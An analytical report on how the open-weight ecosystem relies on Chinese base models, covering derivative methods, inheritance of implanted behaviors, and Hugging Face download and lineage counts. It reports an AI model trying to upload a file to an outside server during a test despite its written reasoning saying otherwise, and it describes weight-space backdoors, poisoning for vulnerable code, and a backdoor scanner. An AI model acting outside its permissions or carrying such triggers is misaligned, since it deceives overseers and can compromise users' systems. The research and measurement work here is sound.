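# Reliance on Chinese base models in the open-weight ecosystem: measurement, inheritance and the cost of switching

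## Base models, derivatives and implanted behaviors

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download. These parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and a modern language model has billions of them. A computer needs the weights, a description of the network's layout and little else to run the model. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own machines without contacting the organization that trained it, and can adjust them for a particular task. Training a capable model from scratch costs far more than adjusting an existing one, so one organization's release often becomes the basis for many other people's products.

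Since 2025, the open-weight base models that others build on have come mostly from China, above all from Alibaba's Qwen series. Researchers can roughly measure how much other people's products rely on Chinese models. That a Chinese publisher has hidden a harmful behavior in any of them is a hypothesis, and a high download count is not evidence for it. Public debate tends to conflate the two. It helps to ask separately how much of what people build and run descends from these models, how much of it would inherit a hidden behavior if there were one, and how hard it would be to switch to something else.

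Developers can release a model's weights without releasing its training data. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a survey of about 1,500 open language models, counts any weights available on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, whatever the license and however little the publisher discloses. Alibaba discloses little about its data, and Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* gives the company a score of 0 for disclosing how it acquired the data to build its models. *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* (Willison, 2025) relays Nathan Lambert's argument that, because the training data is closed, nobody can conclusively rule out that a model would put security holes in the code it writes.

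The base model that developers most often build on has changed twice in about three years. According to Lambert and Brand, Europe led in adoption after the release of ChatGPT entirely because of two models from the French company Mistral, though Meta's early Llama models were also widely used as a base. The United States took the lead after Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 with a permissive license and a range of sizes. Alibaba released Qwen 2.5 that September and Qwen 3 in April 2025, and by early 2026 most new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face were built on Qwen. About a tenth were still built on Llama, although Meta had released few models over the previous year.

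### How one model becomes another

A base model is a released model that someone uses to make another. It may be a raw pretrained model, which only continues text, or one that its publisher has already trained to follow instructions. A derivative is a model made from the base model's weights. Methods of making derivatives differ in how much of the original they preserve.

Full fine-tuning continues training on new examples and can change every weight. If W stands for the original weights, the fine-tuned weights are W + ΔW. The run is usually short compared with the original training, so ΔW tends to be small and most of the base model's abilities carry over. The American company Deep Cogito made Cogito v2.1 this way from DeepSeek-V3, a model by the Hangzhou laboratory DeepSeek. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"* (2026) describes Cogito v2.1 as the leading American open-weight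 model at its release in November 2025.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, the adapter consists of a matrix B with d rows and r columns and a matrix A with r rows and k columns, where r is small, and the model computes with W + BA. If d = k = 4,096 and r = 16, W has about 16.8 million entries and the adapter has 131,072, less than 1% as many. Because W is unchanged, deleting the adapter restores the original model exactly. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, points out that this separation between base and adapter can help with inspection and removal. The separation is lost if someone adds BA into W and publishes only the sum. It also helps only against faults in the adapter, since removing the adapter leaves any fault in the base weights in place.

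Reinforcement learning trains a model with scores rather than the example answers used in fine-tuning. The model attempts a task, a program or a second model grades the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. As in fine-tuning, the run starts from all the original weights and may change all of them or train only an adapter.

Merging combines the weights of models that share a layout, in the simplest case by averaging them. It often does not dilute what was in the parents. If two parents descend from the same base W, their weights are W + Δ1 and W + Δ2, and their average is W + ½Δ1 + ½Δ2. Averaging halves the changes that only one parent had but leaves the shared base intact. A hidden behavior in the base would therefore survive a merge much more easily than one that a single parent had picked up later.

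Quantization stores a model's weights in fewer bits by rounding each to one of a small set of levels. This changes the weights slightly, without further training. In *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, Willison (2026) tried two quantized copies of a model with 125 billion parameters. The copies were 72.5 and 78.9 gigabytes, compared with about 250 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

Unlike these methods, distillation copies no weights. It trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", so the student can inherit only what appears in those outputs. In an example from Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, a DeepSeek model claimed that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, but a student that the San Francisco firm CTGT had distilled from it answered that the evidence shows internment. A student is therefore a derivative of the model whose weights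 it started from, not of its teacher, and students seldom start from random weights. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, it used Qwen and Llama checkpoints as the students, so those models got their starting weights from Qwen or Llama and only training data from R1.

Builders often chain several of these steps. Experiments are needed to determine how much of a hidden behavior would survive the whole chain, and Tanveer warns against assuming without testing that it persists through fine-tuning, merging or conversion.

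### Country, publisher, family, checkpoint

People use "Chinese models" to refer to four different units, the largest of which is the country. Lambert and Brand assign a model to a country by the headquarters of the organization that released it. They call this an imperfect proxy, and it is a poor guide to where a model's weights came from. Cogito v2.1 counts as American under this rule, though its weights come from DeepSeek. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* describes Rakuten AI 3.0 as Japan's largest model at its launch and partly government-funded, but its configuration files showed that it was also built on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is built on Qwen.

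A publisher is the organization that trained and first released a base model. Lambert and Brand list 13 Chinese publishers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Tencent and Xiaomi, and Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, stress how diverse the group is. Evidence against one of these firms would therefore be weak evidence about the weights another had released. The country they share is still relevant to motive. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, argues that the developers of these models increasingly "answer to Beijing". But if Beijing did order these firms to implant a behavior, engineers at each firm would still have to carry out the order in each training run.

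A model family is everything a publisher releases under one name, and a checkpoint is one specific set of weights within it. Lambert and Brand count 66 models in the Qwen3 family. Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B both belong to it but have different numbers of weights, so neither can be a plain copy or fine-tune of the other. If Alibaba implanted a behavior in one, the other would not automatically have it.

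Models in the same family could share an implanted behavior for two reasons. First, they sometimes share ancestry. *Qwen3's Agentic Advance*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports three new Alibaba models "based on" the earlier Qwen3-235B-A22B, one of them a direct update. The phrase is loose, since the new releases include a 480-billion-parameter coding model, about twice the size of the supposed parent. Second, a publisher could produce the same behavior in several models by putting the same doctored data into each training run. Without evidence of either, the family's market share overstates the reach of an implant in one checkpoint, probably by a lot.

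### What counts as an implanted behavior

An implanted behavior is one that the publisher deliberately trained into the weights and did not disclose. A backdoor is an implanted behavior that appears only when a particular trigger is present in the input or setting, such as a phrase, a date or the name of a client. Both definitions require intent, which is the hardest part for outsiders to establish.

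Several things that people call backdoors are not backdoors in this sense. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reports that Qwen often refuses questions about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square and denies that there are forced labor camps in Xinjiang. Anyone can bring out this behavior by asking, so it is better classed as a known trait, even though it looks deliberate. Tampering by outsiders does not qualify either. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* describes how the security lecturer Katie Paxton-Fear spent under $100 to make an open-weight model reliably write vulnerable code. Her demonstration is evidence about what is feasible and about the risk of downloading models from strangers, not about the conduct of Alibaba or DeepSeek.

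CBS News also reports a finding by the consultancy Booz Allen that Qwen wrote code with 130% more security vulnerabilities when told that a project was for the US government. This result is harder to interpret. A backdoor could produce it, but so could an association that the model picked up from its training text without anyone intending it, and counting vulnerabilities cannot distinguish between the two.

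Checksums can detect tampering with a model file after its release, but not behaviors that the publisher implanted. A checksum such as SHA-256 is a short string that a program computes from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different string. If the user gets the expected string from the publisher by a trustworthy route, a match proves that the file is exactly the one the publisher released. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that the delivery company DoorDash told congressional investigators it validates model files this way. If Alibaba had implanted a behavior, however, the genuine file would contain it and the checksum would still match. Checksums also can't show which base model a derivative came from, because every fine-tuned or quantized copy has a new one.

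Inspecting the weights is harder than checking the file. Tanveer altered about 0.0002% of the 2.78 billion parameters in Microsoft's Phi-2 so that the model printed a chosen marker when given a trigger. On eight ordinary reference prompts, the altered model and the original had the same top choice for the next token at every position he tested. He then ran his own scanner on 22 models, five of them backdoored. It labeled four of the five as backdoored, and it labeled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious". Such a tool can help investigate a model that is already under suspicion, but in this test it did not clear any of the clean models.

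### Has it happened?

A search of the public record up to late November 2026 found no confirmed case of a major Chinese publisher implanting a hidden trigger in a released model. Semafor reached much the same conclusion in July, writing that no solid evidence had ever confirmed fears of hidden backdoors. The House Homeland Security Committee's report warns that the models' behavior can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. Uren finds the report "a bit handwavy" on specific risks and remarks that any AI system could contain flaws that are hard to detect. The report also has a classified annex, so the public record may be incomplete. Because detection tools are weak, the lack of confirmed cases is also weaker evidence of safety than it would be for ordinary software.

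The closest thing to a case came in October 2026, when Cohere, a Canadian company whose own models compete with Qwen, was running a security test on Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Cohere had asked the model to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. According to CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026), the model surveyed its host computer and then tried to upload a test file to an Alibaba Cloud server in Beijing, although its written reasoning had indicated that it would not. The attempt failed because Cohere's test environment had no internet connection.

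Cohere said the attempted upload could be a harmless remnant of training environments or a deliberate "call home" mechanism, and that nobody outside the laboratory that trained the model could tell which, according to The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026). Outside researchers favored the first explanation. They argued in The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* that if Alibaba trained the model on thousands of practice tasks that routinely stored files on its own cloud, the model would learn to save files there by default. Critics also objected that Cohere had investigated the cause by giving the model the start of a network command and letting it fill in the address, which steers it toward the behavior under investigation. Cohere replied that the original attempt had happened without such prompting, and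 it published the raw logs. One skeptic who read them accepted that Qwen can invent suspicious addresses but found no confirmation of a backdoor, according to UA.News' *Cohere says Qwen tried to contact a server in China*.

The remnant explanation seems more likely. Nobody has identified a trigger, and it would be odd for a publisher to risk its reputation for a rare upload of placeholder text. But this is a judgment about plausibility, and the logs are not enough to prove it.

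### From a shared base to harm

Suppose that a publisher had implanted a behavior in one checkpoint. The damage to expect over some period would then depend on a chain of quantities:

expected harm = N × s × q × v × h

N is the number of times people use language models in the period, for instance the number of actions software agents take, and s is the share of deployments that descend from the checkpoint, weighted by how much each one runs. The chance that the trigger is present in a given use is q. The survival rate v is the share of triggered trials in which the behavior still appears after any further training or conversion of the deployed copy, and h is the average harm when it appears.

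Cohere's figures illustrate the middle of the chain, even if the cause was innocent. Cohere ran the checkpoint itself, without further training that might have removed the behavior, and saw it in fewer than one in 100,000 actions. A service that handled 10 million agent actions a week could then see up to 100 attempts, CNA reports. The request did no harm in the test because it could not reach the server, but it could have done so from a developer's laptop with normal network access. The risk therefore depends largely on permissions. As Tanveer observes, a model that writes a well-formed command has not executed it, and the surrounding software may still refuse to run it.

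An accidental quirk appears at a steady rate that testers can estimate. With a deliberate trigger, the publisher chooses q and could pick a phrase that never occurs in testing or a date that has not yet come, so that q stays at zero for years and then jumps everywhere at once. The survival rate will also differ between a quantized copy and a heavily retrained one. Multiplying averages is misleading if the lightly altered copies happen to run where the trigger is most common. Calculating the product separately for each kind of derivative and adding the results is safer.

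The formula omits the probability that a publisher implanted anything. A forecast of actual harm would need that probability, but public evidence gives no basis for estimating it.

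## Download and derivative counts on Hugging Face

Measuring s, the share of deployments that descend from a given checkpoint, would require data from every company and laptop that runs a model. Hugging Face publishes cruder data on the models it hosts. It reports how many times each model has been downloaded and which other repositories (pages holding a model's files) name it as their base. Most claims that Chinese models dominate open-weight AI rest on one of these counts, but the published figures vary widely. They put China's share of downloads at 17%, 41% or 56%, and Qwen's share of derivative models at 5% or 69%. Much of the disagreement arises because the figures are shares of different totals.

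### What a download is

Lambert and Brand's *ATOM Report* counts as a download any HTTP request to the servers that host model files, including requests from scripts. Hugging Face's documentation, as Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas* summarizes it, uses a slightly narrower definition that covers only requests for certain files in each repository. One user can still generate many downloads, and some file formats can be counted twice.

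Many of these requests are automated. Software projects commonly run tests whenever a programmer changes the code, often on a fresh computer with nothing saved, so each test has to download its model again. Small models suit this because they download quickly. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki, Lund and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vLLM, a program for serving language models, whose tests fetch OPT-125M, a tiny model that hardly anyone uses for anything else.

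Download counts understate use by large deployments. A company can download a model once, copy it to its own servers and never contact Hugging Face again, and cloud providers keep copies for their customers. Suppose one project's tests download a model 200 times a day, while a bank downloads it once and uses it to answer a million questions a day. After a year the project has added 73,000 downloads and the bank one. A fixed factor can't correct the count, because the error depends on who is downloading and why.

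Longpre and colleagues had better data than the public counter, because Hugging Face gave them logs that record at most one download per user, per model, per day. Under that rule, the project in the example would fall from 73,000 downloads to 365, if all its tests counted as one user, but the bank would still have only one. The rule makes totals much smaller. The 851,000 models in their data received 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. By the public counter, a single small text-search model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, received 1.55 billion in the first seven months of 2026, according to baeke.info (2026). That number comes from a secondhand summary of a Hugging Face report and may be off, but even half of it would be a large difference.

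Hugging Face is also only one of the sites where people download models. Lambert and Brand say meaningful traffic may go uncounted on ModelScope, a similar site that Alibaba runs. This probably lowers the count for Chinese models more than for American ones. They argue that the available usage data still correlate strongly with Hugging Face downloads, so the trends should hold even where the download counts are inaccurate.

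### Downloads by country

Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 models that take in and produce text. They exclude image generators and embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search. By their count, Chinese models overtook American ones in cumulative downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads (56%), American models had 723 million and European models had 163 million. In the 12 months to March 2026, Chinese models accounted for about 1.05 billion of the 1.7 billion new downloads, or 62%.

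The date of the crossover is unreliable because the data source changed at about the same time. Up to 10 July 2025, the series uses monthly histories that Hugging Face supplied for six leading organizations, from which Lambert and Brand filtered abnormal spikes. From August, they added unfiltered figures from their own daily scraper. The lead itself is better supported. It grew from 23 million at the start of August 2025 to 428 million seven months later, and stray spikes could have created it only by adding hundreds of millions more downloads to China's total than to its rivals'. Automated tests that fetch small Qwen models could still account for part of it. Lambert and Brand also give their overall total for the same period as 2.04 billion in one place and "over 3 billion" in another. Their regional figures add up to the smaller number.

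Longpre and colleagues find a much smaller gap, with China at 17.1% of downloads and the United States at 15.8%. These shares cover only models that first appeared between August 2024 and August 2025. The study counts a download only if it occurs within a year of the model's creation, because old models go on collecting automated downloads for years after people have stopped choosing them. Under the same rule, the United States has 27.5% of downloads since 2020 and China has 6.3%.

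The Stanford analysis by Meinhardt and colleagues gives the same figures, 17.1% and 15.8%, so it should not count as a second measurement. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* describes these figures as shares of all downloads that year, omitting that they cover only new models.

The percentages are low because more than half of downloads are not assigned to any country. Independent users had uploaded 33.8% of what people downloaded, and international or online groups another 23.8%. One account, lmstudio-community, had 16.4%, more than the entire United States. It republishes other organizations' models in forms that run on personal computers. When someone downloads its copy of a Qwen model, the download counts toward lmstudio-community, not China. The 17.1% figure therefore underestimates the share of downloads that contained weights from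 China. In some of their other analyses, Longpre and colleagues instead trace each model through its declared parents to the root model and credit that model's publisher.

In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) puts the Chinese share of downloads over the past year at 41%. The American share was 36.5%, according to daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*, which gives the period as February 2025 to February 2026. These figures are close to those of Longpre and colleagues only after uploaders without a country are removed from the earlier data. China has 40% of the remaining downloads, which are 42.4% of the total, and the United States has 37%. The periods differ, so the match may be partly coincidence, but the most likely explanation is that Hugging Face's percentages leave out most independent uploaders.

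China accounts for 52% of combined Chinese and American downloads in the data of Longpre and colleagues, 53% in Hugging Face's and 61% in Lambert and Brand's. By 2025 China had a modest lead among recent models overall and a clear lead among language models.

### Counting derivatives

Someone who uploads a derivative to Hugging Face can declare its base model, and Hugging Face counts derivatives by adding up these declarations. In March 2026 it counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, or more than 200,000 including every model tagged Qwen. Its next report, dated 14 August 2026, gave 151,448 for Qwen and 82,506 for Google, as quoted by Constellation Research. The Qwen figure was 2.6 times Meta's, which puts Meta at about 58,000. Users were uploading roughly 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day.

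Hugging Face's fall report, published on 30 November, put the count at more than 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news article. That is an average increase of at least about 170 a day since mid-August.

These totals mix different kinds of derivative. An undated table on Hugging Face lists 134,553 for Qwen, which would date it between the March and August counts. About 70% of these (94,320) were adapters, which contain none of Qwen's weights and are useless without the original model. Another 28,908 were fine-tuned models and 9,564 were quantized copies. Google had more fine-tuned models than Qwen, with 32,433, although its total was only 74,703. DeepSeek had 7,439 derivatives of all kinds. Without adapters, Qwen would still lead, but only by about 40,200 derivatives to Google's 35,800. However, Google's count probably includes many derivatives of older models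 for sorting text and images, which aren't substitutes for Qwen.

A declared derivative can also be a repackaged model rather than a new product. In the first seven months of 2026, most of the American open models above 100 billion parameters were Chinese models that someone had fine-tuned, quantized, converted or adapted to particular hardware, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article on the August report. The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD each released more than 200 repositories, and AMD uploaded many converted copies of very large models. Such a copy helps people who had already chosen the Chinese model run it on AMD's chips, so it is evidence of demand for the model but only weak evidence that American developers are building on it.

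Programs that identified themselves as AI agents created about one in seven new repositories in September 2026, counting datasets and apps as well as models, 凤凰网 reports. Automation may therefore be adding to derivative counts, as it does to download counts.

Lambert and Brand try to limit their count to derivatives that people use. They start from the same field, which records the parent as an organization and a model name, and keep a derivative only if its parent is among their 1,500 language models and the derivative has more than five lifetime downloads. The download threshold removes uploads that only their maker used. They keep adapters but exclude re-uploads in GGUF and MLX, two file formats for running models on personal computers, because a popular small model can attract dozens of these without anyone having adapted it. Lambert and Brand attribute a June 2024 jump in Qwen's numbers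 mostly to spam that the filters missed.

With these filters, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. All Chinese publishers together had 70% that month, so Qwen made up almost all of the Chinese share. The Decoder, citing the Stanford analysis, reports a consistent figure of 63% for Chinese base models in September 2025. But 69% is probably higher than Qwen's usual share in this period. Lambert and Brand describe its share between May 2025 and March 2026 as 40% or more and slowly growing, and Alibaba released Qwen3.5 in February 2026, which may have raised that month's figure.

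Both counts miss some descendants because many uploaders don't name a parent model and others name an intermediate copy. The third-largest source of derivatives in Hugging Face's August count was Unsloth, an account that publishes quantized and ready-to-tune versions of other organizations' models, many of them from Qwen. A model fine-tuned from Unsloth's copy of Qwen probably appears under Unsloth.

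### From 5% to 69%

Qwen's measured share on Hugging Face depends heavily on the denominator. Hugging Face had 2.96 million public model repositories at the end of July 2026, according to 华尔街见闻, up from 2.43 million at the start of the year. The 151,448 Qwen derivatives in the August figures were therefore 5.1% of all public models. Lambert and Brand use a different denominator and report 69% for the same base models on the same site.

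The 5% figure describes everything ever uploaded (a stock) and the 69% figure describes what was new in one month (a flow), but this difference explains little of the gap. The number of public models grew by 530,000 in seven months, or about 2,500 a day, and 180 to 210 of each day's additions were Qwen derivatives. Qwen's share of new repositories was therefore only 7% to 8%.

Most of the difference comes from which repositories are counted. Millions of them declare no parent or are not language models. The undated table lists the 20 organizations with the most derivatives, about 424,000 in total, and Qwen has 32% of those. The list includes image generators and older models. Qwen's share rises to 69% when the count is limited to a single month and to recent language models with more than five downloads.

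Something like Lambert and Brand's figure, allowing for the high month, is the right one to use for which language models people adapt today. The 5% is also correct, but it mainly reflects how much else is on Hugging Face. Neither figure measures how heavily anyone uses the adapted models.

The main counts differ on several points at once:

| Count | Result | Period | Models included | Stock or flow | Independent uploaders |
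|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Brand, downloads | China 1.15 billion, US 723 million | November 2023 to March 2026 | About 1,500 language models | Stock | Left out |
| Lambert and Brand, derivatives | Qwen 69% | February 2026 | Derivatives of those models, after filters | Flow | Included; credit goes to the base model's publisher |
| Longpre and colleagues, downloads | China 17.1%, US 15.8% | August 2024 to August 2025 | All kinds, if new in that year | Flow | Separate categories, 57.6% with online groups |
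| The Decoder, on the Stanford analysis | Chinese base models 63% | September 2025 | New fine-tuned models | Flow | Included; credit goes to the base model's developer |
| Hugging Face, spring report | China 41%, US 36.5% | February 2025 to February 2026 | Not clearly stated | Flow | Apparently mostly left out |
| Constellation Research, on the August report | Qwen 151,448, Google 82,506 | Up to August 2026 | All repositories that declare the base | Stock | Included; credit goes to the base model's publisher |

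### Alibaba's figures

Alibaba's own figures are larger. In an emailed statement in August 2026, the company said it had released more than 460 Qwen models, which had led to more than 300,000 derivatives (Fortune, 2026). In the same article, Fortune put downloads of Alibaba's models at more than 3 billion in six months, compared with Hugging Face figures for 2026 of 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. Diario TI attributes the 3 billion figure to Hugging Face, but Fortune gives no separate source for it. Because no counting method has been published, the figure is best treated as the company's own.

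Alibaba's figure of three billion downloads in six months, an average of 500 million a month, is hard to reconcile with the independent data. Lambert and Brand recorded 153.6 million Qwen downloads in February 2026, more than twice the combined 71.2 million of the next eight organizations, and 942.1 million in total up to March. Monthly downloads may have more than tripled by summer. Alibaba's figure might also include other sites, its own cloud or other people's derivatives, in which case comparing it with Hugging Face's figures for Google and Meta is misleading.

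Alibaba's earlier claim about downloads was more accurate. According to Inc. Russia, the Qwen team told the news agency Xinhua in January 2026 that its models had reached 700 million downloads on Hugging Face. That is roughly consistent with Lambert and Brand's series, which implies about 788 million at the start of February.

The derivative claims are consistently higher than the strict count. The Qwen team claimed more than 180,000 in January, two months before Hugging Face counted 113,000 declared derivatives and 200,000 models with a Qwen tag. The company may be using the looser definition. It may also be including models on other platforms, as CCPIT, China's trade promotion council, implies when it contrasts the 300,000 figure with 151,448 "on Hugging Face alone". In either case, the 300,000 figure cannot be used to estimate how many distinct models contain or need Qwen's weights.

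### Most repositories barely matter

Downloads are concentrated in a small share of repositories. As of the August report, 85.6% of models on Hugging Face had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of repositories (about 44,000) accounted for 99.2% of all downloads, according to 华尔街见闻. If Qwen's 151,448 derivatives follow the same pattern, about 22,000 of them have reached 200 downloads. Some of the others may be run privately, which download counts don't include, but most are probably abandoned experiments.

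Hugging Face's spring report seems to misstate how concentrated downloads are. It says that the top 200 models, or 0.01% of the total, make up 49.6% of downloads. Longpre and colleagues give the same 49.6%, but for a sample that combines the 200 most downloaded models from each of 265 weeks. That sample contains 2,875 different models, which is still only about 0.15% of the 1.88 million on the site at the time.

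The open-weight ecosystem relied on a few publishers before DeepSeek and Qwen became popular. In the data of Longpre and colleagues, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had between 40% and 60% of downloads before late 2022. Downloads then spread across many more developers until 2025, when concentration began to rise again. Longpre and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek and Qwen may be leading this new consolidation.

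### Small Qwen models and large DeepSeek models

Small models account for most downloads. Among models of known size, those below 1 billion parameters account for 83% of Hugging Face downloads and those above 100 billion for 1%, 华尔街见闻 reports. Language models are larger than the site's average model, but even among those that Lambert and Brand track, about three quarters of downloads are of models below 10 billion parameters.

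Qwen's lead comes mainly from this size range, where it has 44% of downloads. Six Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters received 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, about as many as all models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral and three Chinese companies combined. Above 250 billion parameters, DeepSeek leads with 47%. This is the only size class in which Qwen has no significant lead, according to Lambert and Brand.

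Automated tests inflate the download counts of small models, and private copies hide some use of large ones, so raw downloads probably overstate Qwen's use relative to DeepSeek's. Data from Longpre and colleagues support this. When they removed repeated requests and counted only new models, DeepSeek had 9.6% of downloads and Qwen 4.6%. DeepSeek's R1 caused a sensation in January 2025, in the middle of the period they studied, which must account for some of the reversal. Traffic records, such as those from the routing service OpenRouter, are a better measure of large models' use. Lambert and Brand also propose a Relative Adoption Metric that compares each model only with others of similar size.

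The model family that leads a size class may not have the most popular model in it. Lambert and Brand list the ten most downloaded models in each of seven size classes as of 23 May 2026. The top model was Chinese in three classes: Qwen3-0.6B below 1 billion parameters, Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct between 1 and 5 billion, and DeepSeek-R1 above 250 billion. American models came first in the other four. In one of these, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 152.4 million downloads and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had 133.8 million.

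Alibaba is so far ahead because it has many popular checkpoints. The seven lists contain 27 Qwen checkpoints, with about 1.32 billion downloads in total. The most popular, Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, had 206.8 million, or 16%. If Alibaba had implanted a behavior in that checkpoint alone, it would be present in about one in six of these Qwen downloads.

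## Tracing which models descend from which

Counts of derivatives depend on uploaders to name the parent model. On Hugging Face, they do this in base_model, an optional field in the structured data at the top of a repository's model card, or documentation page. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, an uploader enters one parent for a fine-tuned model, adapter or quantized copy, and a list of parents for a merge. Hugging Face infers the type of relationship unless the uploader states it. The instructions don't mention any check of the model's weights against those of the declared parent.

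Uploaders often leave the base_model field empty without meaning to hide anything. A Hugging Face employee, davanstrien, proposed filling it in for one of IBM's own models in *add base model metadata* and for an Nvidia model in *Add base model metadata*, and the owners accepted both changes. Another employee, julien-c, in *[metadata] Also specify base_model here to display in the hub UI*, made the same suggestion to bartowski, a major re-uploader of other people's models, who replied, "I'll have to include that from now on".

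A model's origin is also easy to conceal. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" without anyone disclosing its origin. The files of a full fine-tune or a merge contain all the weights, so the model can run under a new name with no parent listed. An adapter is harder to disguise, because its users need to know which model to attach it to. The declared total therefore probably counts adapters built on Qwen more completely than full fine-tunes of it.

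Even accurate tags can produce different counts when a model descends from a re-uploaded copy. If someone fine-tunes Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model, Hugging Face credits Unsloth. Lambert and Brand would drop the derivative unless Unsloth's copy is on their list of tracked models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* would trace it back to Qwen if Unsloth had declared the copy's parent. For a merge, the paper follows only the first parent listed, so a merge of Llama and Qwen models would count entirely as whichever the uploader listed first.

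### Family trees at scale

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) contains the largest published set of family trees, based on the metadata of all 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face. The metadata included 191,072 declared links from a fine-tuned model to its parent, so only about 10% of the models were declared as fine-tunes. Most of these families are shallow. Counting only fine-tuning links, about 21% of the declared fine-tunes also had a recorded grandparent and 6% a great-grandparent. With other kinds of derivative included, a few lineages are almost 40 generations deep. A more typical tree, that of IBM's Granite 3.1, has 147 models in five generations. Only two of the IBM model's 18 children have descendants of their own.

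Laufer and colleagues don't report what share of models lacks a declared parent. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, say that fewer than 30% of the models on Hugging Face specify a parent. The rest include models trained from scratch, which have no parent to declare. The figure is also rough. Horwitz and colleagues say in one place that over 60% of models have no model card and in another that over 50% don't, whereas Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67%. The two teams may have treated nearly empty cards differently.

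Horwitz and colleagues used the declared links to draw a first "model atlas" of about 63,000 models. The atlas has 28 separate groups, and the language model group contains almost a third of all the models. Merging is about 35 times more common among language models than among vision models, so the difficulty of crediting several parents mainly affects the models this report is about.

Other documentation is a poor substitute for a missing tag. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's model card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of derivatives' cards contain wording that suggests a program wrote them. In 15% of the parent-child pairs they compared, the license had changed, usually from restrictive terms to permissive ones and sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's license. Anyone using licenses to identify Llama or Gemma descendants would miss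 those whose license had changed in this way.

Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, try to fill some of the gaps automatically. They studied 317,133 language models from a January 2025 snapshot and found more than half of the fields for license and reuse method (how a child model was made, such as by fine-tuning or merging) empty. Their classifier predicts missing fields from a model's tags and from the names of the settings in its configuration file, which describes the network's layout. With the predictions added, the number of chains whose methods they could trace roughly quadrupled, from 31,795 to 131,788. The 75.9% expansion reported in the abstract is the share of the final total that the predictions added.

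The classifier does not identify a model's parent when it is undeclared, and the parent is the most important field for measuring reliance on Qwen. The snapshot may also have been truncated by a spreadsheet, because it has 1,048,575 entries, exactly the number of rows that fit below the header in an Excel worksheet.

### Comparing weights

If the weights of two models are public, anyone can test whether the models are related without asking either publisher. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) does this by using the models' hidden units, which compute intermediate values. Each layer contains thousands of these units, and their order is arbitrary, because shuffling them and rearranging their connections to match leaves the model's answers exactly the same. Training starts from random numbers, so unit 17 in one model would resemble unit 17 in a separately trained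 model only by chance. Fine-tuning, however, changes each unit only slightly and leaves it in place.

The basic test has four steps:

1. Take the same weight matrix from both models, with one row for each of the h hidden units.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of every row in the first matrix with every row in the second. It is 1 if two rows point in the same direction and near 0 if they are unrelated.
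3. Find the one-to-one pairing of rows with the greatest total similarity, and write π(i) for the row paired with row i.
4. Measure how closely the pairing follows the original order, using Spearman's rank correlation:

r = 1 − 6 Σ (π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1))

With four units, the pairing 1, 2, 3, 4 gives r = 1 and the pairing 3, 1, 4, 2 gives r = 0. The last step converts r into a p-value, the probability of a pairing at least this orderly if the models had been trained independently. Real layers have so many units that even a small r gives a very low p-value. With 4,096 units, r = 0.1 gives a p-value below one in a billion.

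Zhu and colleagues ran tests of this kind on all 210 pairs of 21 models that share the Llama 2 layout and detected all 69 related pairs. One of the models, Llemma, was trained on a further 750 billion tokens after Llama 2, equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's original training. The tests also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, descends from Llama 2-70B.

If the test's assumptions hold, the tester sets the false-positive rate by choosing a p-value threshold. A threshold of 0.001 wrongly links an average of one unrelated pair in a thousand, so comparing a model of unknown origin with 1,500 candidate parents would be expected to produce one or two false matches. But the related pairs in the study had extremely small p-values, so a tester could use a far stricter threshold and still miss few of them.

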